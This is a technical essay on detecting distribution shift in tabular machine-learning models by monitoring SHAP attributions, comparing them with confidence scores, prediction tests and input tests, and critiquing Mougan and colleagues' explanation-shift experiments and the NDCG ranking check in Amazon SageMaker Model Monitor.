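According to Mougan and colleagues, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues were the first to use explanations to monitor a model. In *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees* (2020), they used SHAP values to find previously unnoticed bugs in a data pipeline. The SHAP software still has a function for this, listed in its *API Reference* as a monitoring plot. An analyst plots one feature at a time and looks for jumps or drifts, which can reveal problems such as a sudden change of units. However, someone has to inspect the plots, and separate plots don't show whether two features' attributions have become correlated.

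Amazon's cloud service automates a coarser check, which Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*. It ranks the features by their overall attribution in the training data, ranks them again on live data, and compares the two orders. The measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines:

NDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ].

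Here fᵢ is the feature in place i of the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and a(f) is a feature's attribution score in the training data. NDCG is 1 if the order has not changed. Nigenda and colleagues include the training scores so that, if two features fall by the same number of places, the one that mattered more in training counts for more. The service raises an alert if NDCG falls below 0.9. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021), which describes a companion tool, gives the same formula and threshold.

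Suppose three features have training scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third moves to first place and the other two each drop one place, NDCG is 0.84 and the service raises an alert. But if the first two swap places, NDCG is 0.91 and it raises no alert, even though the model's most important feature has changed.

The live attributions affect NDCG only through their order, so it would still be 1 if they all became ten times larger. Mougan and colleagues demonstrate this weakness with a uniform shift of two features. For example, the model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ might have independent features with standard deviation 1, whose means both rise from 0 to 1. With the training data as background, the attributions are 3x₁ and x₂.

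| | Feature 1, training data | Feature 1, new data | Feature 2, training data | Feature 2, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 2.39 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 1.17 |

Analysts usually rank features by their mean absolute attribution. By this measure, the first feature is three times as important as the second both before and after the shift, so NDCG stays at 1. If the features are normally distributed, a linear detector trained on the attributions reaches an AUC of 0.84.

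The example works only if the training mean remains the baseline. Mougan and colleagues' formula subtracts the new mean from the new data, which would cancel the shift and leave the distribution of the attributions unchanged. Their simulation does show the intended result. They trained XGBoost on the target X₁²X₂, then raised the means of both features from 1 to 2. The distributions of the attributions changed, but the features' order of importance didn't.

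Rankings are still easy to compute and explain, and the Amazon service can check them hourly, but it is less clear how reliable the alerts are. Nigenda and colleagues' case study of alarms uses a measure of bias between groups. About 200 rows were often enough for that measure, but this doesn't show how many rows a stable ranking needs or how well the 0.9 threshold works.

### When two features become correlated

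Tests on one feature at a time can miss a change in how features occur together, as the documentation of Alibi Detect, a library of drift detectors, warns. Mougan and colleagues argue that attributions can reveal such a change even when an analyst tests them one at a time. Their Example 4.1 uses a linear model,

f(x) = γ + ax₁ + bx₂.

In the training data, the two features are independent and normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. In the new data, each feature has the same distribution as before, but their correlation is now ρ.

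This example doesn't support the argument when the training data is the background. The attribution to x₁ is then a(x₁ − μ₁) for every row, old or new, which is x₁ shifted and rescaled. Since the distribution of x₁ has not changed, neither has the distribution of its attribution. The same is true of x₂, so testing the attributions one at a time gives the same result as testing the features one at a time.

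The joint distribution of the two attributions does change, because they are now correlated, and a flexible detector can find this change. If a and b are positive and ρ = 0.5, the two attributions have the same sign in half of the reference rows and two-thirds of the new ones. A detector that checks only whether the signs match has an AUC of 0.58. But the same check works on the raw features after they are centered at zero, so attributions offer no advantage here.

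A linear detector finds no difference. It scores each row by a weighted sum of the attributions, and in both samples this sum is normally distributed with the same mean, whichever weights the detector uses. The correlation changes only the sum's spread. A random new row is therefore as likely to score above a random reference row as below it, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

Mougan and colleagues reach a different result because they recompute the value function, v in the Shapley formula, on the new data. Their printed formula for v({1}), the expected output given x₁, leaves out some terms. The full expression is

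v({1}) = γ + ax₁ + b[μ₂ + ρ(σ₂/σ₁)(x₁ − μ₁)].

The term in square brackets is the expected value of x₂ given x₁, which depends on x₁ now that the features are correlated. Averaging over the two orders of adding the features gives the attribution to x₁:

S₁ = a(x₁ − μ₁) + (ρ/2)[b(σ₂/σ₁)(x₁ − μ₁) − a(σ₁/σ₂)(x₂ − μ₂)].

This attribution has a different distribution. For example, if a, b and both standard deviations are 1 and ρ = 0.5, its variance rises from 1 to 1.31. So Mougan and colleagues are right that the attribution differs from a(x₁ − μ₁), but only with the recomputed value function. Even then, both attributions have a mean of zero, so a linear detector still has an AUC of 0.5.

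Recomputing the value function also has a drawback, because the same applicant can get different attributions in different months even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. It would also hide the uniform shift in the previous example, because subtracting the new mean removes it. An analyst who tests attributions one at a time needs the old baseline for that example and a new value function for this one, so no single choice works for both.

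Mougan and colleagues found a very clear shift when they simulated correlated features, but they used a different kind of model. They trained XGBoost to predict the product of two independent features, then raised the correlation between the features to 0.2. With 50,000 rows in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values were 0.33 and 0.60 for the features and below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for both attributions.

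A fixed background is enough to explain this result. If the model learned the product exactly, f(x) = x₁x₂, each feature's attribution would be half the prediction, x₁x₂/2. The mean attribution would be 0 when the features are independent and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.2. Individual attributions can therefore reveal a change in correlation if the model has learned an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. But in this simulation, a test on the predictions should detect the same change, because each attribution is about half the prediction.

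### Choices that change the result

In SHAP, the analyst can choose a link function, which sets the scale of the model output being explained. This scale is commonly either the probability p or its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If an applicant's probability of a high income rises from 0.98 to 0.998, the attributions rise by a total of 0.018 on the probability scale but by 2.3 on the log-odds scale. The log-odds scale therefore emphasizes changes among applicants about whom the model is already nearly certain, even when those changes would not alter any decision.

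The choice also affects whether changes in correlation show up. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so the argument about Example 4.1 applies directly on that scale. On the probability scale, each feature's effect depends on the others, and a new correlation can shift individual attributions. A model with several classes adds another choice, because each class has its own attribution vector. One can also explain the model's loss instead of its output, but that requires labels.

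Using a fixed sample of training data as the background data gives every row the same baseline, so a shift in the attributions always comes from a shift in the inputs. Background data is optional in skshift. If a user supplies none for a tree model, SHAP uses the number of training rows that reached each branch. In their 2022 workshop paper on explanation shift, Mougan and colleagues used this method, along with a version for linear models that accounts for correlations between features.

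One experiment compared interventional and observational Shapley values to test whether the treatment of correlations mattered. It used data from California and Puerto Rico, a linear model and a linear detector. For the income task, the AUCs agreed to five decimal places. But for a linear model, both kinds of attribution are linear functions of the inputs, so a linear detector can usually compensate for the difference by changing its weights. The experiment was therefore almost bound to find no effect, and it doesn't show that the choice is harmless for tree models.

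By the same reasoning, when the detector and the monitored model are both linear, the detector is equivalent to a linear classifier trained on the raw values of the features the model uses. A penalty on large coefficients can break this equivalence.

An explanation shift detector can use LIME instead of SHAP as its attribution method. LIME creates variations of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Mougan and colleagues found that detectors using SHAP and LIME performed similarly in a simulation with correlated features and on income data that included an ethnic group missing from the training data.

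However, LIME's results depend on how the analyst defines the neighborhood around an input, and two very similar inputs can get quite different attributions. This instability could cause false alarms or hide a real shift. Limiting the number of features that LIME explains makes it faster, but the detector then can't detect changes in the attributions of the omitted features.

An operator can read a linear detector's coefficients, but the detector misses some shifts that a tree can find. In the example with degrees and working hours, logistic regression has an AUC of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for a tree. The regression's weighted sum puts full-time graduates at one end of the scale and part-time applicants without degrees at the other. These are the two groups that grew, so the gains cancel out.

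More flexible detectors don't always do better on real data. In one of Mougan and colleagues' comparisons, the monitored model was XGBoost and the new data contained a group missing from its training data. Logistic regression had the highest AUC of seven detectors, at 0.619. An XGBoost detector reached 0.583 and a single decision tree 0.522. The monitored model and the data were the same each time, so an AUC can't be interpreted as a measure of shift unless the detector is named. New AUCs are comparable only with past ones from the same setup.

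An alternative is to test each feature separately. *SWIFT*, a library by the developer wlazlod for monitoring tree models, divides each feature's range at the points where the model's trees split it. It replaces each value with the average SHAP value of its interval in the reference data, then measures how far the distribution of these averages has moved. The resulting score is small for a feature that has little effect on the model. But each replacement value depends on only one feature, so a change in the correlation between features can't affect the score by itself, even if the model has learned an interaction. The library's alarms also use permutation p-values, which don't depend on scale, so it can still flag a feature with a negligible effect.

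Shifts are harder to detect in small samples. If half of each sample is held out and there is no shift, the AUC will still exceed roughly 0.60 about one time in twenty with 100 rows per sample. That threshold falls to 0.53 with 1,000 rows and 0.51 with 10,000. A shift that produces an AUC of 0.55 would therefore usually go unnoticed with 100 rows but be obvious with 10,000. If applications arrive slowly, the detector may need weeks of data to find a moderate shift.

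Calculating Shapley values directly takes far more computation than MSP, which uses only the output that the model has already produced. The direct calculation considers every subset of the features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so a background sample of 100 rows requires about 100,000 model evaluations for a single applicant. With 20 features, it would require about 100 million.

For tree models, SHAP has a much faster algorithm that uses the structure of the trees. Mougan and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with four virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, using data with about a million rows and 20–25 features. In their timing tests, LIME took far longer than the tree algorithm because it has to fit a separate model for every row. Training the detector adds computing time, as does repeating that training to set the alarm threshold. However, if the background data stays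 fixed, the attributions need to be computed only once and can be reused for every resample.

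## What can attributions reveal that confidence cannot, in principle?

If the background data stays fixed, an applicant's attributions determine the model's prediction, and a yes-or-no model's prediction determines its confidence. Neither step works in reverse. Attributions therefore contain at least as much evidence of a shift as confidence does, and sometimes much more. Whether the extra evidence is related to errors depends on how accuracy varies among inputs with the same confidence.

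### From inputs to confidence

A yes-or-no model and its explainer produce four quantities in order:

input x → attributions S(x) → prediction p → MSP.

SHAP computes the attributions from the input. Their sum plus the base value equals the prediction p, which is the efficiency property. MSP is the larger of p and 1 − p. So each quantity is a function of the one before it, and the functions are the same for old and new data.

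A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* applies to any such chain. Let P and Q be the distributions of the reference data and the new data, and let V(P, Q) be their *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. For any function g,

V(P, Q) ≥ V(g(P), g(Q)),

where g(P) is the distribution of g(x) when x comes from P. The reason is simple. Anyone who knows x can calculate g(x), so every rule for sorting rows by g(x) is also a rule for sorting them by x. The best rule based on x must be at least as good as the best rule based on g(x).

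The distance has a direct meaning for a detector. If half the rows come from each sample, the derivation in *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) implies that the best possible detector puts a share (1 + V)/2 of them in the right sample. With V = 0.30, that is 65%. The theorem also covers more than this one distance. According to *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), processing the data orders the best test's whole trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, so the best achievable detector AUC can't rise either. For the four quantities, this gives

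V(inputs) ≥ V(attributions) ≥ V(predictions) ≥ V(MSP).

A one-to-one transformation loses no information, as *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) notes. The transformation from inputs to attributions is one-to-one for a linear model that uses every feature.

In the small income model, each of the four kinds of applicant gets a different prediction, but there are only three levels of confidence. At least two kinds therefore share a confidence level, and confidence alone cannot distinguish them.

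| | Prediction | MSP | Reference share | New share, first shift | New share, second shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, full-time | 0.80 | 0.80 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Degree, part-time | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| No degree, full-time | 0.30 | 0.70 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| No degree, part-time | 0.10 | 0.90 | 25% | 40% | 25% |

The first shift is the earlier example in which education and working hours became correlated. V is 0.30 for the inputs, the attributions and the predictions, but only 0.15 for MSP. The best detector AUC is 0.65 for the first three and 0.61 for MSP.

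In the second shift, every part-time graduate has moved to full-time work. The share of predicted high earners doubles from 25% to 50%, but MSP has exactly the same distribution as before, so no MSP monitor could detect the change, however much data it had. Attributions reveal the change, but so do the predictions, so an operator can detect it without computing Shapley values by monitoring p instead of the larger of p and 1 − p.

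Mougan and colleagues prove the middle step of the chain for single inputs by showing that if two inputs get different predictions, at least one of their attributions must differ. If the base value is fixed, every prediction shift is therefore also an explanation shift. This step also requires attributions that sum to the prediction, which LIME's local approximation doesn't guarantee, so a LIME-based detector could miss a prediction shift.

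The ordering is only about changes in the inputs, so it doesn't help with a pure concept shift.

### Energy, ensembles and limited data

When the model has a single logit, energy is as informative as the prediction, so it fits easily into the chain. Energy would then reveal the graduates' move to full-time work.

A model with several classes has an attribution vector for each class, and explaining only the top class can miss a shift that confidence scores detect. Suppose SHAP explains only the top logit, which is 4 for each of two people. The first person's other logits are 2 and 1, which gives an energy of −4.17 and an MSP of 0.84. The second person's are −1 and −2, which gives an energy of −4.01 and an MSP of 0.99. Their attributions to the top logit can be identical, since both sets have the same sum. If they are, replacing people of the first kind with people of the second would change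 both confidence scores but not the attributions.

The ordering holds again if SHAP explains every logit, because the attributions and base values together determine all the logits. For a model with 1,000 classes, however, this requires 1,000 attribution vectors per input.

The disagreement within an ensemble can't be calculated from any one network's attributions. Suppose birthplace and language almost always go together in the training data, and one network uses only language while another uses only birthplace. If applicants then arrive from new places but speak the usual mix of languages, the first network's attributions stay the same, but the second network's predictions can change, and so can the disagreement between the two. An operator who explained only the first network would miss a shift that the ensemble could reveal. Computing attributions for every network would make them at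 least as informative as the disagreement again, but would take several times as much computation.

The inequality also assumes the best possible detector, which in practice would take unlimited data. With limited data, discarding information can help. For example, if a model adds up 25 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of every feature rises by 0.1, then the mean prediction rises by 2.5, which is half the prediction's standard deviation of 5. A test of the mean prediction would have an 80% chance of detecting this with about 60 rows per sample, using a p-value threshold of 5%.

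Each attribution moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A classifier trained on all 25 attributions could detect this shift as well as one could from the prediction if it weighted them equally, but it would have to learn those weights from a few dozen rows. The shift is therefore likely to show up first in the prediction.

### A correlation that grows step by step

Attributions do better when a shift affects only part of the model. Mougan and colleagues simulated such a case with the target

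Y = X₁X₂ + X₃,

where all three features are standard normal. They trained boosted trees on data in which the features were independent, then raised the correlation ρ between X₁ and X₂ in the new data from 0 towards 1. Each feature keeps its own distribution throughout.

Suppose the model has learned the target exactly. Revealing x₁ alone doesn't change the expected output, because x₂ averages zero in the background data. The product contributes only when both features are known, so x₁ and x₂ share it equally. The three attributions are

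x₁x₂/2, x₁x₂/2 and x₃.

In the reference data, the product has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a correlation of ρ, its mean becomes ρ. The first attribution is half the product, so its reference standard deviation is 1/2 and its mean rises by ρ/2, or ρ standard deviations. The prediction's mean rises by ρ, but its reference standard deviation is √2 because x₃ adds variance, so the rise is only ρ/√2, or about 0.71ρ, standard deviations.

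A test of means needs a number of rows inversely proportional to the square of this move, so testing the prediction takes twice as many rows as testing the attribution. At ρ = 0.2, an 80% chance of detection requires roughly 390 rows per sample with the attribution and 780 with the prediction.

The advantage grows with the number of unaffected features. If the model added 24 independent features to the product instead of one, the prediction would have a standard deviation of 5, and testing it would take 25 times as many rows as testing the first attribution. Testing all 26 attributions requires a stricter threshold, which roughly doubles the rows required, but that is still about a twelfth of the number required to test the prediction.

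Confidence does much worse. This task predicts a number, so it has no MSP, but the problem can be seen in a classifier whose log-odds equal x₁x₂ + x₃. Its MSP depends only on the absolute value of the log-odds. Reversing the signs of x₁ and x₃ in every row changes the correlation between x₁ and x₂ from ρ to −ρ and reverses the sign of the log-odds without changing their size. MSP therefore has exactly the same distribution at ρ = 0.5 as at ρ = −0.5, although the mean log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. For the same reason, a small correlation has little effect on MSP. At ρ = 0.2, the mean of the squared log-odds rises by only 4%, from 2 to 2.08.

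Mougan and colleagues compared monitoring methods by calculating the Pearson correlation between each method's measure of shift and ρ. Two of their measures use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another, and bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

| What the method monitors | Method | Correlation with ρ |
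|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Classifier two-sample test | 0.99 |
| Attributions | NDCG of the feature ranking | 0.52 |
| Predictions | Wasserstein distance | 0.97 |
| Predictions | Classifier two-sample test | 0.96 |
| Predictions | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty | Bootstrap estimate | 0.26 |
| Inputs | Classifier two-sample test | 0.18 |
| Inputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature | 0.01 |

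These figures agree with the theory about attributions and predictions, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.97 is tiny, partly because a Pearson correlation measures how steadily a signal grows, not how early it becomes detectable. A signal could follow ρ perfectly and still be too weak to trigger an alarm. The mean prediction rises by exactly ρ, so it makes sense that the Wasserstein distance follows ρ closely. This comparison doesn't show the twofold saving in rows. Mougan and colleagues also plot the AUCs of the three classifiers, and the one trained on attributions has the highest sensitivity.

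The poor result for uncertainty is more relevant to confidence, but the 0.26 comes from a bootstrap estimate for a regression model, so it doesn't directly measure how well MSP or energy scores would perform.

Detection from the inputs performs worst in this table, even though the inputs come first in the ordering. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test fails because it examines each feature separately, and no single feature's distribution has changed. The classifier fails because it is a logistic regression, which can only add up the features and can't calculate the product x₁x₂. When ρ is small, that product contains nearly all the evidence of the shift, even for the best possible detector on the inputs. The monitored model has already learned the product, and the attributions contain it in a form that a linear detector can use. A tree-based detector could also find the product in the raw inputs,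 given enough rows.

### A large explanation shift that does no harm

A shift leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged when changes in two features cancel out. In Example 4.3 of Mougan and colleagues, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and X₂ is uniform between 1 and 2. The target is their sum plus noise, and the optimal model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the new data, the two features swap ranges.

The sum of the two features has the same distribution in both samples. This distribution is triangular, running from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2. The paper calls it uniform, but the error doesn't affect the argument. A detector trained on the predictions has an AUC of 0.5, and so would one trained on any confidence score calculated from them.

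With the training data as background, the attributions are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5.

| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to feature 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution to feature 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The ranges don't overlap, so even the simplest detector separates the samples perfectly, with an AUC of 1. This proves that an explanation shift can occur without any prediction shift. But the target in the new data is still the sum of the features plus noise, so the model is as accurate as before, even though the explanation shift is the largest possible. Checking the range of either raw feature would also reveal the shift, so attributions aren't needed to detect it.

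The model stays accurate because it has learned a rule that still works outside the training ranges. Boosted trees would not stay accurate, because all the new values lie beyond their outermost splits. They would predict about 2 for every new row, while the true values ran from about 1 to 3. That shift could well be harmful, but any prediction monitor would detect the collapse to a single value. Mougan and colleagues say they used boosted trees to simulate these examples, yet they report no change in the distribution of predictions, which is the result expected from the linear model.

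### Equal confidence, unequal accuracy

An explanation shift that leaves confidence unchanged can also be harmful. Suppose a lender's model learned a crude rule that anyone with a steady salary (feature A) or a guarantor (feature B) has an 88% chance of repaying, and anyone with neither has a 12% chance. All current applicants have exactly one of the two, so the model predicts that everyone will repay, with a confidence of 0.88.

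If the background data is a single applicant with neither a salary nor a guarantor, the base value is 0.12. A salaried applicant then gets an attribution of 0.76 for A and zero for B, and an applicant with a guarantor gets the reverse. The two applicants have different attributions even though their predictions are identical.

The model is underfitted because the two groups repay at different rates. Its prediction is correct for 90% of salaried applicants and 70% of those with a guarantor. In the reference data, 90% of applicants are salaried, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.88. This equals the average confidence, so the model looks well calibrated. If the mix reverses and 90% have a guarantor, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.72. Confidence remains 0.88 for every applicant, while a detector trained on the attributions has an AUC of 0.90.

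The same alarm could occur with no loss of accuracy, or even with a gain.

| Accuracy with salary | Accuracy with guarantor | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after | Average confidence | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With two groups, the change in accuracy is the change in the mix multiplied by the accuracy gap between the groups, which is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 in the first row. The detector AUC depends only on the change in the mix.

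This leads to a general condition. Let a(c, s) be the model's accuracy on inputs with confidence c and attribution pattern s, and assume it stays the same after the shift. Accuracy on the new data is

Σ P_new(c, s) × a(c, s).

Attributions add information about error only if accuracy differs between attribution patterns at equal confidence. Otherwise, a(c, s) is just a(c), the sum becomes Σ P_new(c) × a(c), and the distribution of confidence is enough to calculate the new accuracy.

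Attributions can add information about error only where the model's probabilities are wrong for some groups of inputs. If a model had learned the true probability for every input, it would be right on 88% of inputs with a confidence of 0.88, whatever their attributions looked like. Adding information beyond a monitor of predictions is harder, because accuracy must differ between attribution patterns that have the same prediction. Suppose a model is less accurate about the full-time graduates it predicts to be high earners than about the part-time graduates it predicts to be low earners. Even if both groups had the same MSP, they could be told apart by their predictions, without attributions.

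Attributions can also miss a gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose the lender's model ignored birthplace, which was unrelated to the other features, and was right about 90% of people born in one region and 70% of those born in another. If the mix of birthplaces went from 90/10 to 10/90, accuracy would again fall from 0.88 to 0.72. The attributions to birthplace would all be zero and the rest would keep the same distribution, so the explanation shift detector would raise no alarm, although a test on the raw inputs would. Ignoring changes in unused features prevents false alarms only when those features are irrelevant to the answer, and an underfitted model may leave out a feature that matters.

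### Measuring the gap

*Grouping loss* measures how much accuracy varies among inputs with the same confidence. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probability of a correct prediction among those inputs, averaged over confidence levels. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) developed a way to estimate it in *Beyond calibration*. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have a high grouping loss, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies grouping loss to language models.

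Accuracy can be measured for a group of inputs even though the true probability for each input is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, for any division of the inputs into regions, the variance between the regions' accuracies at equal confidence is a lower bound on the grouping loss. Attributions are a function of the inputs, so the regions can be defined by attribution pattern. For the lender, the variance is only 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.0036, but the 20-point gap in accuracy between the regions lowers overall accuracy by 16 percentage points when the mix changes.

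An operator with labelled held-out data could therefore check the condition before deployment. They would sort the rows into perhaps 15 bins by confidence, train a small decision tree to divide each bin into regions using half of its rows, and compare the regions' accuracies on the other half. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for two effects that inflate the differences between regions. First, if two regions of 100 rows both have a true accuracy of 88%, their measured accuracies will typically differ by about 4 points by chance. Second, rows in the same bin have slightly different confidences and may differ in accuracy for that reason alone.

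The method found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 ImageNet-trained image classifiers when they were tested on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Its regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what type of rendition it showed. Corrupted photos gave similar results, but ordinary ImageNet photos showed little or no grouping loss. A language model trained to recognize five topics also had grouping loss on questions about five unseen topics, with no evidence of it on the familiar ones.

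Recalibrating the models didn't remove the problem. Recalibration replaces each confidence level with a more accurate one, so two groups that had the same confidence before still do afterwards. Any number the lender used in place of 0.88 would still be wrong for at least one of the two groups.

So confidence does leave out information about errors, particularly on shifted data, where a monitor needs it. But Perez-Lebel and colleagues divided the inputs using the networks' last hidden layer and didn't test whether attributions would separate the accurate groups from the inaccurate ones. Their results also suggest that the check before deployment could miss the accuracy gaps. If the gaps appear mainly after a shift, accuracy could be equal across attribution patterns in the reference data and still differ widely in the new data.

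## Which detector does better on tabular data?

On tabular data, attributions detect a shift about as well as simple tests on the inputs or the predictions, and in one experiment they clearly beat a measure of the model's uncertainty. A short search found no study that compares attributions with MSP, energy and deep ensembles on the same tabular shift. Few experiments check whether an alarm coincides with a loss of accuracy.

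### A group missing from the training data

Mougan and colleagues trained income models on US census records of white people, then applied them to data that included a group missing from training. They tried Black, Asian, American Indian, mixed-race and other respondents in turn. Ethnicity was not an input to the models, so the new group was detectable only through features related to ethnicity.

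They raised the group's share of the new data in steps and calculated the Pearson correlation between that share and each signal. They monitored an XGBoost model and a logistic regression, and used a separate logistic regression as the explanation shift detector. The margins of error come from ten bootstrap samples.

| What the method monitors | Method | Logistic model | XGBoost model |
|---|---|---|---|
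| Attributions | Classifier two-sample test | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Attributions | NDCG of the feature ranking | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs | Classifier two-sample test | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions | Wasserstein distance | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Predictions | Classifier two-sample test | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty | Bootstrap estimate | 0.73 | 0.74 |

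With XGBoost, the explanation shift detector tied with the Wasserstein distance between predictions, and a plain test on the inputs scored 0.99. All three scores have margins of error of about 0.01, so the experiment shows no advantage for attributions over the best simple methods. Mougan and colleagues write that explanation shift detects this kind of shift better than the best baselines. Their results don't support that claim, but they do support the paper's other statement that the difference from the input test is statistically insignificant.

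Attributions clearly outperformed the uncertainty estimate, which scored 0.74 with a margin of 0.12. That estimate comes from copies of the model trained on resampled data, so it is the method in the comparison closest to an ensemble.

For the logistic model, the classifier two-sample test also scored much higher on attributions (0.98) than on predictions (0.67). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test scored 0.97 on the same predictions, so they contained evidence of the shift that the logistic detector missed.

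Mougan and colleagues did not include MSP, energy or deep ensembles. They argue that many OOD methods were designed for neural networks that process images and text, and often can't be applied directly to other models. That is a good reason to leave out methods that use a network's hidden layers, but not to leave out MSP, because XGBoost and logistic regression both output a probability.

The comparison probably included an equivalent of energy. In a yes-or-no model, energy always falls as the predicted probability rises. A two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on the order of the values, so it gives the same result for energies as for probabilities. If Mougan and colleagues tested predicted probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, energy would have scored the same 0.96 as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on XGBoost's predictions. The table has no equivalent of MSP, because MSP gives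 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 the same score.

### Why almost every method scored well

A correlation with the group's share is a weak test of a detector. Suppose a detector has an AUC of A when every new row comes from the unseen group. If only a share π of the rows do, a random new row comes from the familiar population with probability 1 − π, and in that case it is as likely to score below a random reference row as above it. The AUC is therefore

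AUC(π) = 0.5 + π(A − 0.5).

This is a straight line for any value of A, so weak and strong detectors both have a correlation of 1 with the group's share, apart from sampling noise.

| Share of new group | Weak detector (A = 0.55) | Strong detector (A = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.505 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.80 |

With 1,000 rows in each sample, an AUC has to reach about 0.53 to count as evidence of a shift. The strong detector would reach that when the group made up 10% of the new data, and the weak one only at 60%. The correlation doesn't measure this difference, which would matter a great deal to an operator.

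The same argument applies to the other distances. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap and the Wasserstein distance for a single quantity are exactly proportional to the group's share. Average MSP would also change linearly with that share, unless the model was equally confident about both populations. A low score, such as the bootstrap estimate's 0.74, therefore suggests that the signal was weak compared with the noise. The high scores don't show which of the other methods would raise an alarm first.

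The model's error rate also changes linearly with the new group's share of the data. If the model errs on 15% of the familiar population and 25% of the new group, its overall error rate rises by more than a tolerance of 5 percentage points once the group makes up more than half of the data. If it errs on 15% of both, the shift is benign at every share. A detector with A = 0.65 and 10,000 rows per sample would raise an alarm at a share of about 7% in both cases. Mougan and colleagues compared the signals with the size of the shift, not with the loss of accuracy, so their experiment can't distinguish these two cases.

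NDCG doesn't follow the straight-line rule because it depends on the order of the features, which changes in jumps. Mougan and colleagues compared NDCG with explanation shift again on four census tasks: predicting income, employment, whether a person had moved house in the past year, and whether their commute took more than 20 minutes. Black respondents were the missing group in each task. NDCG was unstable and often leveled off, and Mougan and colleagues reported that it failed at shares above roughly 20–40%.

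Leveling off is a weakness mainly for an operator who wants to know how large the shift is, because a signal that levels off can still be high enough to trigger an alarm. To compare the two methods, Mougan and colleagues plotted NDCG as (1 − NDCG) + 0.5. On that scale, the alert threshold of 0.9 in Amazon's service becomes 0.6, so a curve would trigger an alert only if it rose above 0.6 before leveling off.

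### Changing the model and the detector

Mougan and colleagues compared seven detectors on six kinds of income model, including XGBoost, again with a group missing from training. Detector AUC ranged from 0.520 to 0.625 across the 42 combinations of detector and model. With 1,000 rows per sample, the lowest AUC would not trigger an alarm, but the highest clearly would.

Averaged over the six monitored models, the AUC was 0.54 when the detector was a single decision tree and 0.60 when it was ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients. Averaged over the seven detectors, the AUC ranged from 0.55 when the monitored model was a decision tree to 0.59 when it was a logistic or ridge regression. So the choice of detector affected the result at least as much as the choice of model. Mougan and colleagues conclude from a separate experiment that the detector's complexity matters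 less than the model's, but the kind of detector can still matter.

The monitored model's complexity had a large effect on detection. The detector found almost no shift when the model was a decision tree with only one or two levels of splits. The AUC rose as the tree gained levels or the boosted model gained trees. A tree with one split uses a single feature and can give only two predictions, so its attributions change only if the new group falls on one side of the split more often than the old population did.

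Mougan and colleagues describe such simple models as unaffected by the shift, but they found only that the attributions were unaffected. Accuracy could still fall because of a feature the model leaves out, as with the lender's model that ignored birthplace.

Mougan and colleagues found the same pattern in Stack Overflow's survey of software developers, which has over 70,000 responses and more than 100 features. They trained models to predict the pay of developers in the United States and then added developers from Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Canada or France. The detector's AUC depended on the country and on the kind of model. Pay for the same job differs between these countries, so concept shift is likely and the predictions could be badly wrong, but they don't report the error in predicted pay for this experiment.

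### When rankings stay the same and accuracy falls

*FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) measured performance and found that SHAP rankings can stay the same while a model gets much worse. FMMO is a monitoring framework that combines several signals and raises an alert if any one of them changes.

The experiments used random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost models, trained on five datasets: COMPAS (7,214 records from the US justice system), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), a survey of household spending (16,789 rows), crime statistics for 2,215 communities, and 25,000 synthetic rows. The test data was then corrupted in one of two ways. Gaussian noise added a random amount to each value. The other method, labelled "uniform noise", multiplied each value by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down by an amount chosen to substantially reduce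 the model's performance.

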